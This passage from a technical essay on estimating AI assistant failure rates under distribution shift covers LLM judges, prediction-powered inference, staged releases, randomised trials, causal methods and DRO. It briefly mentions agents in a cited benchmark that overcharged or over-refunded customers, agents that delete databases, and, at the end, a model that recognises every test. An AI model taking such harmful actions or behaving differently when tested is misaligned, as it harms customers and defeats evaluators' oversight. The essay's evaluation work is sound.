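where $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $p$ is the rate according to the judge and $d$ is how often the judge and the humans disagree. Suppose a judge in deployment A catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 human labels, the margin shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.3, as if the company had about 425 human labels.

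A judge without access to the customer's product version might catch only 40% of failures. It would report a failure rate of 15.2%, which is too low. The combined estimate would still centre on 29.0%, but its margin would be 6.1 points, barely better than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ from the data, so a poor judge gets less weight. The best value here is about 0.55, which gives a margin of 5.7 points.

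*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search engines, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. It checks the result on a public benchmark and on an A/B test in a live product.

#### Where the human labels come from

The guarantee requires the human labels to be a random sample of the same population as the automatic verdicts. Reusing the test labels and running only the judge on deployment violates this requirement. On the test, the weaker judge gives a failure rate of 8.7% and the true rate is 10.6%, so the correction is 1.9 points. Adding that to the judge's 15.2% in deployment A gives 17.0%, far below the true 29.0%. The correction is too small because the judge misses a share of failures, and deployment A has many more failures than the test.

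An evaluator can instead correct for the judge's two error rates, with the same algebra as for reopened conversations:

$$\frac{0.1515-0.05}{0.40-0.05}=29.0\%$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) says that its corrected estimate stays unbiased when the calibration and test data differ, under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild and realistic. For the formula above, the assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same in both datasets.

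A hidden confounder can change the judge's error rates between the test and deployment. Suppose the judge catches 60% of failures when the key fact is present but 20% when it's missing. It then catches about 40% of failures in the test and 24% in deployment A, where most failures involve a missing fact. Correcting deployment A's results with the error rates from the test therefore gives a wrong estimate of the failure rate, 15.7%. A new sample of human labels from deployment avoids this error.

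### When the sample contains no failures

For serious harms, the company hopes to find no cases at all. If harm occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac3n$$

Finding no harm in 200 conversations shows only that the harm rate is probably below 1.5%. With 3,000 conversations, the upper bound falls to 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 harms a month in a service with a million monthly conversations. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations with no harm.

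At that scale, an automated judge has to do most of the checking, and the harms it misses weaken the bound. If it detects only half of all harms, a clean result gives an upper bound of $6/n$. The company also has to know the judge's detection rate, which is difficult to estimate with hardly any real examples of the harm. Deliberately difficult tests can supply examples, but the judge may detect those more easily than the harms that occur in ordinary use.

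The ceiling applies only to the population the company sampled. If a sensitivity parameter allows any kind of case to become up to five times as common in the next deployment, the ceiling rises to $15/n$.

### Releasing in stages

The main objection to labels from deployment is that the company gets them only after people have used the system. A staged release limits how many people are exposed. The company could give the assistant to 1% of customers, label 200 of their conversations, and expand only if the failure rate is acceptable. In deployment A, those 200 conversations would include about 58 failures, whereas a full launch with 10,000 conversations would include 2,900.

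This works only if the first users resemble the later ones. If the company invites volunteers and gets mostly experienced customers, perhaps only 10% of their queries will lack the key fact. The expected failure rate in this group is 10.6%, with an interval from 6.3% to 14.9%. The company would then confidently expand to a population where the assistant fails 29% of the time. Choosing the first 1% at random from all customers avoids this problem.

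Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a company tests at the usual 5% level after each of five equal stages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Stricter thresholds at each stage can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A small first stage also can't rule out rare harms, so the company might restrict actions such as issuing refunds until it has seen more of the assistant's conversations.

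#### Comparing use with no use

A failure rate doesn't measure whether customers are better off with the assistant. To find out, the company could randomly assign customers to the assistant or to human staff. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers such trials, which measure the causal effect of AI access or use on people's performance or wellbeing. Randomisation gives both groups about the same mix of hidden characteristics, so a confounder can't explain a difference between them.

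In AI trials, people in the control group may use a chatbot anyway, the developer may update the model during the study, and participants may ignore instructions for using it. If 30% of the control group uses the assistant and benefits as much as the treatment group, a true effect of 10 points will look like 7. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and monitoring compliance. They also set a stricter significance level than usual, 0.005, for new causal claims.

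Even a perfect trial can give the wrong answer for another population. Suppose human staff ask for any missing fact and fail on 15% of queries whether or not the user leaves one out. In a trial with customers like those at site 1, the assistant fails on 10.6% of queries, which is better than staff. In deployment A it fails on 29%, almost twice the staff rate. Randomisation removes the confounding between who uses the assistant and how well they do, but the assistant's benefit still depends on how many users leave out the fact. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore state the population, task, setting and AI system to which a result applies, and treat a single study as evidence about that configuration.

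### Reading the logs

Labels can show that the assistant fails on 29% of queries, and the transcripts may help explain why. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs during a benchmark. This can also help with deployment records. If the company read 50 failed conversations and saw that users often mentioned their product version only after a wrong answer, it could make a good guess at the hidden variable. It could then have staff code a sample of conversations for the missing fact, or change the assistant to ask for it.

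In a case study of an airline customer-service benchmark, the paper examined how often agents completed a task on all five attempts. It found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this score understate the agents' ability by nearly 50%. It also found failures in the logs that the score did not reflect and that would probably be catastrophic in deployment. Its examples from earlier work include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

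How carefully the company has to read its logs depends on what it wants to know. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the search should above all avoid missing any. To estimate how often something happens, the company needs a random sample and consistent labelling. Some confounders aren't recorded in the logs. For example, a user who gets a wrong answer, never mentions the product version and never comes back looks the same there as one who got the right answer.

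### Late, missing and outdated outcomes

Outcomes often take time to appear. If half of the failures in deployment A are discovered only after a month, the measured rate in the first week will be 14.5%, below the limit of 20%. The company can avoid this underestimate by waiting the same length of time for every conversation before it counts failures, but more customers will use the assistant in the meantime.

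User feedback is also selective. If customers who got a wrong answer are twice as likely to fill in a survey, the survey will show a 45% failure rate. If they are half as likely, because they have given up on the company, it will show 17%. A small random sample with persistent follow-up is usually more useful than a large collection of voluntary feedback, although some customers will still refuse to answer.

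People also change how they use a system as they get to know it. Customers may learn to state their product version, which would lower the failure rate, or they may begin to trust the assistant with harder questions. A software update may also change the assistant. Labels from the first week describe that week's users and that version of the assistant, so the company has to keep sampling.

Even continuous sampling can't anticipate the next change. If the company started selling to a new group of customers and 70% of queries lacked the key fact, the failure rate would be 38.2%, well above the range estimated from deployment A. The reopening rate would rise from 45% to 59%, which would warn the company to label a new sample at once. But the company wouldn't get this warning if a new problem didn't make users reopen their conversations.

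## Causal methods and DRO compared

Before launch, the support company has no scored conversations with its new customers, so any forecast requires an assumption. Causal-structure methods assume that some mechanisms stay fixed, while DRO assumes that the deployment distribution lies in a stated set of distributions.

| | Causal-structure methods | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Certain mechanisms are the same in the test and in deployment | The deployment distribution is in the uncertainty set |
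| Data needed | Scored test cases and deployment inputs, plus several sites if there is no causal graph | Scored test cases |
| Result | A forecast if the risk is identified, otherwise a range | A ceiling |
| Effect of a confounding shift | The forecast is usually wrong if the graph omits the confounder, and the range can be very wide if the graph includes it | The ceiling can be too low if the set is small or covers only inputs |
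| Results for the support assistant | 13.1% (graph without a hidden confounder), 29.0% (line through two sites), 11.1% (randomised query lengths), 0–100% (users and interface may both have changed) | 15.2% (worst site), 21.5% (KL radius 0.05), 31.2% (KL radius 0.156) |

Every figure in the last row is the same for deployments A and B. The line through two sites is right for A and the randomised experiment is right for B, but each is off by 17.9 points for the other deployment. All three DRO ceilings hold in B, but only the highest holds in A.

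A wrong causal forecast can be too high or too low, but a DRO ceiling gives false reassurance only when it's too low. A cautious company can therefore enlarge the set, though it will then reject some good launches. With a limit of 20%, a ceiling of 31.2% would stop the company from launching in B.

### A causal model can define the uncertainty set

A company can combine the two approaches by using a causal model to decide which distributions belong in the uncertainty set. Anchor regression and partial transportability both do this. Bellot and van der Schaar build the set from several environments, using every combination

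$$Q=\sum_e \alpha_e P_e,\qquad \sum_e\alpha_e=1,\quad \alpha_e\ge-\kappa$$

With $\kappa=0$ the combinations are ordinary mixtures, as in group DRO. A positive $\kappa$ allows negative weights, which extend the differences between environments beyond what anyone has observed. For a fixed system and $n$ environments, the highest risk over this set is

$$(1+n\kappa)\max_e R_e-\kappa\sum_e R_e$$

because the worst case gives every environment the lowest allowed weight and adds all the remaining weight to the worst one. For the company's two sites, the ceiling is 15.2% at $\kappa=0$, 19.8% at $\kappa=1$ and 29.0% at $\kappa=3$.

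The set with $\kappa=3$ is just large enough to contain deployment A. The two sites differ only in their mix of hidden groups, so the set contains only changes in that mix, and its ceiling is therefore lower than the 31.2% ceiling of the KL ball that contains A. The company doesn't need to know what the groups are. The set excludes deployment B, so the ceiling happens to hold there but isn't guaranteed to. The company has to choose $\kappa$ using outside knowledge, as it would a KL radius.

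Bellot and van der Schaar mainly want to train new predictors. With a hidden confounder, a predictor that uses the true causal coefficients makes errors that are correlated with its inputs. Ordinary training removes that correlation by choosing different coefficients, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to remove it in every environment. Under Bellot and van der Schaar's assumptions, the causal coefficients instead leave a correlation that is the same in every environment. They therefore minimise

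$$\frac1n\sum_e R_e(\beta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla_\beta R_e(\beta)\big)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\beta R_e$ shows how the loss in environment $e$ would change if the coefficients $\beta$ changed. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training. A large $\lambda$ pushes the solution towards the causal coefficients, provided that the environments differ enough to identify them.

### Why neither kind of predictor is always better

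The support example shows a trade-off that Bellot and van der Schaar describe more generally. With a hidden confounder, the causal solution does best if something strongly shifts the observed inputs. In B, for example, the causal effect of query length gave the right forecast for the new text box. The correlational solution, which minimises average error in the available data, does better if the hidden variable itself shifts, as in A, where the correlation between length and failure gave the right forecast for the new users.

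The linear model used above to explain anchor regression shows the same pattern. In that model, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ is hidden. These are the mean squared errors of the two solutions:

| Change in deployment | Causal coefficient (1.00) | Ordinary least squares (1.67) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Something raises $X$ by 1 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Something raises $X$ by 5 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
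| $H$ rises by 2 | 21.0 | 10.3 |

When $H$ rises by 2, $X$ rises by 2 and $Y$ by 6. Least squares predicts a rise of 3.3 in $Y$, while the causal coefficient predicts only 2 because it doesn't account for the correlation between $X$ and $H$. If only $X$ shifts, the causal coefficient predicts better once the shift exceeds 2.

Bellot and van der Schaar report coefficients from a similar simulation with two inputs, of which only the second causes the outcome. The true coefficients are 0 and 1. Ordinary training gave 0.91 and −1.02, and IRM gave 0.75 and −0.76, so both relied heavily on the wrong input. VREx (variance risk extrapolation), which penalises differences in average loss between environments, gave 0.14 and 0.62, and their own method gave 0.01 and 0.95. But the equations they print can't have produced these numbers, because those equations make the outcome zero in every case when the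 confounder is switched on.

### The dispute over causal predictors

If causal relationships are the stable ones, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular datasets. They sorted the input features into well-supported causes of the outcome, arguable causes, features that the outcome affects, and the rest.

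Nastl and Hardt found that predictors using all the features did better than predictors using only causal features, both on familiar data and in new domains. Adding features that the outcome affects, as a disease affects its symptoms, also improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and VREx typically did about as well as standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in the data, including invariant causal prediction, selected features no better than those on the researchers' own longer list. The findings didn't change when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying individual features.

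In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these datasets don't meet the conditions under which causal theory predicts an advantage. They looked at the three datasets (income, public health insurance and voting) where causal predictors fell furthest behind. Many features labelled causal, such as birthplace and race in the income data, had the largest conditional shifts, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable non-causal ones.

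Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal labels are wrong or confounders are missing. But they examined the shifts one feature at a time, which leaves another possible explanation. In causal theory, the outcome's distribution is guaranteed to be stable only given all the direct causes together, so its distribution given any one of them could shift even if the labels were right and nothing was hidden.

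Their reply defends the theory better than the practice. A developer can't check before deployment which relationships will shift, and the study tested the obvious substitute, picking features that experts believe are causes. If experts working with well-understood census and health data can't list the causes completely enough for the theory to apply, a company is unlikely to manage it for chatbot transcripts, which aren't already divided into features.

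An evaluator similarly has to choose which recorded variables to use when correcting a score. The support company needed data on reopened conversations to tell A from B, even though reopened conversations don't cause failures.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounding. In their account, features that don't cause the outcome can still help predict it, because they carry information about a hidden variable that does. They also argue that one relationship that holds everywhere is the wrong goal when the confounder shifts.

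#### A relationship that reverses in pooled data

Their main illustration is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within every group reverses when an analyst pools the groups. One set of their simulations uses the equations

$$X=0.3\,U+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X-2U+\varepsilon_Y$$

The hidden variable $U$ has an average of −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Suppose $U$ has variance 1 within each environment, and the noise terms also have variance 1. Then $Y$ rises by 0.45 for each unit of $X$ within each environment. But the environment with the higher average $X$ has a much lower average $Y$, so in a regression on the pooled data, $Y$ falls by 1.07 for each unit of $X$.

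In a new environment where $U$ averages 4, $X$ averages 1.2 and $Y$ averages −6.8. The pooled regression predicts an average $Y$ of −1.3. Using the true causal coefficient of 1 gives +1.2, which is even further off. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, VREx and group DRO learned the wrong relationship, much as pooled regression did.

Giving the model summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of $X$, improves the predictions. The model can then learn one slope within environments and another between them. The slope between environments is −5.67, which gives exactly −6.8 for the new environment. This is the same extrapolation as the company's line through two sites, and it fails in the same way if something other than $U$ raises the average of $X$.

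#### Splitting up predictive information

Reddy and colleagues support this with a decomposition of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $\Phi$ be the features a model extracts from its inputs, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\big]+\tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\big]$$

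The first term is the information the features carry about the outcome within an environment, and the second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. The brackets measure differences between environments. Many robust training methods are designed to change one part of a bracket. DANN, for example, makes features look alike in every environment, which lowers $I(\Phi;E)$. Because $I(\Phi;E)$ has a plus sign in the formula, lowering it can make the predictions less informative.

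The formula follows from expanding $I(\Phi;Y)$ in two ways and averaging the results. Reddy and colleagues then claim that under hidden confounding, if all the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes all the inputs, everything in the brackets cancels:

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)$$

A model should then learn as much as it can about each environment separately, which would favour methods such as a mixture of experts over a single invariant predictor.

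The proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that one bracket can't be positive and the other can't be negative. But the two brackets are always equal, since each is $I(\Phi;Y)-I(\Phi;Y\mid E)$, so the claim holds only if both are zero, which hidden confounding doesn't guarantee. In a pool of half test queries and half queries from deployment A, query length gives 0.068 bits of information about failure, of which 0.013 come from the brackets.

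The cancellation may still be a good approximation for real data. Reddy and colleagues' estimates put the second bracket between −0.05 and 0.01 bits in the eight datasets they measured. Their estimates of conditional shift are impossibly high, but because the two brackets are equal, the other three estimates for each dataset can be used to correct them. The corrected values are between 0.02 and 0.42 bits, so the outcome given the inputs does seem to shift, but far less than they reported.

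#### Accuracy on real datasets

Reddy and colleagues also compared two ordinary training methods with three robust ones on these datasets. The ordinary methods were a neural network and XGBoost, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new domains. The first three columns average over five random choices of training settings. The last column comes from a separate experiment on five of the datasets, in which they chose the best settings using familiar data.

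| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features added | All features | All features, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 | not tested |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 | 80.89 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 | 79.64 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 | 65.48 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 | not tested |

For the four methods other than IRM, nearly all the benefit of extra features came from the arguably causal ones. Adding the rest changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.3 points. These averages suggest that the strict list of causes was too short, and give little evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

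The tuned results also weaken the case against group DRO. It averaged 1.25 points below the neural network, with most of that gap coming from the hospital readmissions dataset. On the other four datasets, the average gap was about half a point. The tuned and untuned columns cover different datasets, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

IRM's low score looks more like a failure to train than a failure to generalise. On the diabetes data, its accuracy in the new domain was 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points between runs, and it was just as inaccurate in the training domains. On three other datasets, its accuracy was identical to two decimal places across five random seeds, which is what we'd expect if the model made the same prediction for everyone. These scores may be a reason not to use IRM, but they are poor evidence about whether invariant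 relationships exist.

XGBoost's lead also has several possible explanations. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, say that boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, handles hidden confounding shifts more effectively than existing specialised methods. But they also mention explanations proposed earlier, such as lower variance, better feature selection and better handling of missing variables. Some of these would help even without a hidden confounder.

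Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, warn that flexible models may learn associations created by a hidden confounder instead of stable signals. Their method shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, since a confounder that affects many inputs will mostly show up there. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, want a model to keep this information. It is useful for tracking a confounder that shifts, but harmful if something else moves the inputs in those directions.

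### Whether benchmarks can settle the dispute

Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf r$ contains the features they call non-causal, and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. They trained linear models with $s=1$. The model with all the features did better when $s$ stayed at 1, and the model with only $x$ did better when $s$ changed to −1, which reverses the relationship between $\mathbf r$ and the outcome.

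We can work out where the ranking changes. Write $V$ for the variance of $\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r$, and suppose that $\mathbf r$ is unrelated to $x$ and training data are plentiful. The mean squared errors are then

$$\text{all features: }1+(1-s)^2V,\qquad \text{only } x\text{: }1+s^2V$$

The causal predictor performs better once $s$ falls below one half, so the relationship has to lose more than half its strength but doesn't have to reverse. However, $\mathbf r$ appears in the equation that produces $y$, so it would count as a cause of $y$ in a structural causal model. The simulation therefore compares a stable feature with unstable ones, and the result doesn't depend on whether the stable feature is causal.

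Machlanski and colleagues also argue that, in general, a small shift may not be enough to remove the advantage of a predictor that uses unstable correlations. They connect this to a "spurious correlation reversal" condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo described in 2024. A benchmark without shifts large enough to remove this advantage will favour models that use every correlation, even if those models would fail badly when the unstable correlations reverse.

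Bellot and van der Schaar trained models for three medical tasks. The first was to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and a hospital in Guangzhou. They deliberately reversed the mix of sources, so that 80% or 90% of the pneumonia cases came from the US source in training but only 10% did in the test. The second task was to detect Parkinson's disease from speech recordings, with different kinds of recordings in training and testing. The third was to predict survival after heart failure in a new study, after they had removed patients' ages to create a hidden confounder. The table shows test accuracy in per cent; guessing would give about 50%.

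| Method | Pneumonia | Parkinson's disease | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 53.0 | 69.9 | 75.2 |
| IRM | 58.6 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| VREx | 57.7 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| Bellot and van der Schaar's method | 63.1 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

After the reversal, ordinary training was barely better than guessing, although its accuracy on the training data was 91.6%. Group DRO didn't help, because the association had the same direction in both training environments, so no mixture of them reverses it. IRM and VREx did somewhat better. In the heart failure task, where the confounder was hidden but nobody engineered a reversal, these four methods were within half a point of one another. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this suggests that hidden confounding alone doesn't determine which method performs best.

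A collection of ordinary datasets can show which methods tend to work for the kinds of shift it contains. A benchmark with a constructed reversal shows what happens in a bad case, but not how often such cases occur. To apply either result, a company has to judge which benchmark its deployment resembles, and it can't determine that from more benchmark scores.

### When to use each family

A causal method is the better choice when the evaluator knows what changed and can observe enough to calculate its effect. In the support example, the company would know which of its two forecasts to trust if it knew whether the interface or the mix of users had changed. Newer causal methods, such as the one proposed in *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026), are designed to allow for hidden confounding, but they still need some part of the system to stay fixed.

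DRO suits an evaluator who can't say which mechanism will change but has a record of how much past deployments differed from their tests, preferably across a variety of deployments. It also suits decisions that need only a worst-case bound, such as whether to let an assistant issue refunds.

If the evaluator knows something about both, it's usually better to combine them. Suppose the company is confident that only the share of missing facts will change, and that it won't exceed 60%. The failure rate is 6% with the fact and 52% without it, so the ceiling is

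$$0.4\times6\%+0.6\times52\%=33.6\%$$

A KL ball would need a much larger radius to cover the same shift, and would then include many other changes that the company has good reason to rule out.

Causal methods and DRO both fail when deployment changes in a way that the causal graph omits and by more than the DRO uncertainty set allows. A model that recognises every test is an extreme case. Its test results can't provide the failure rate that a causal graph would need or show how large the DRO set would have to be.
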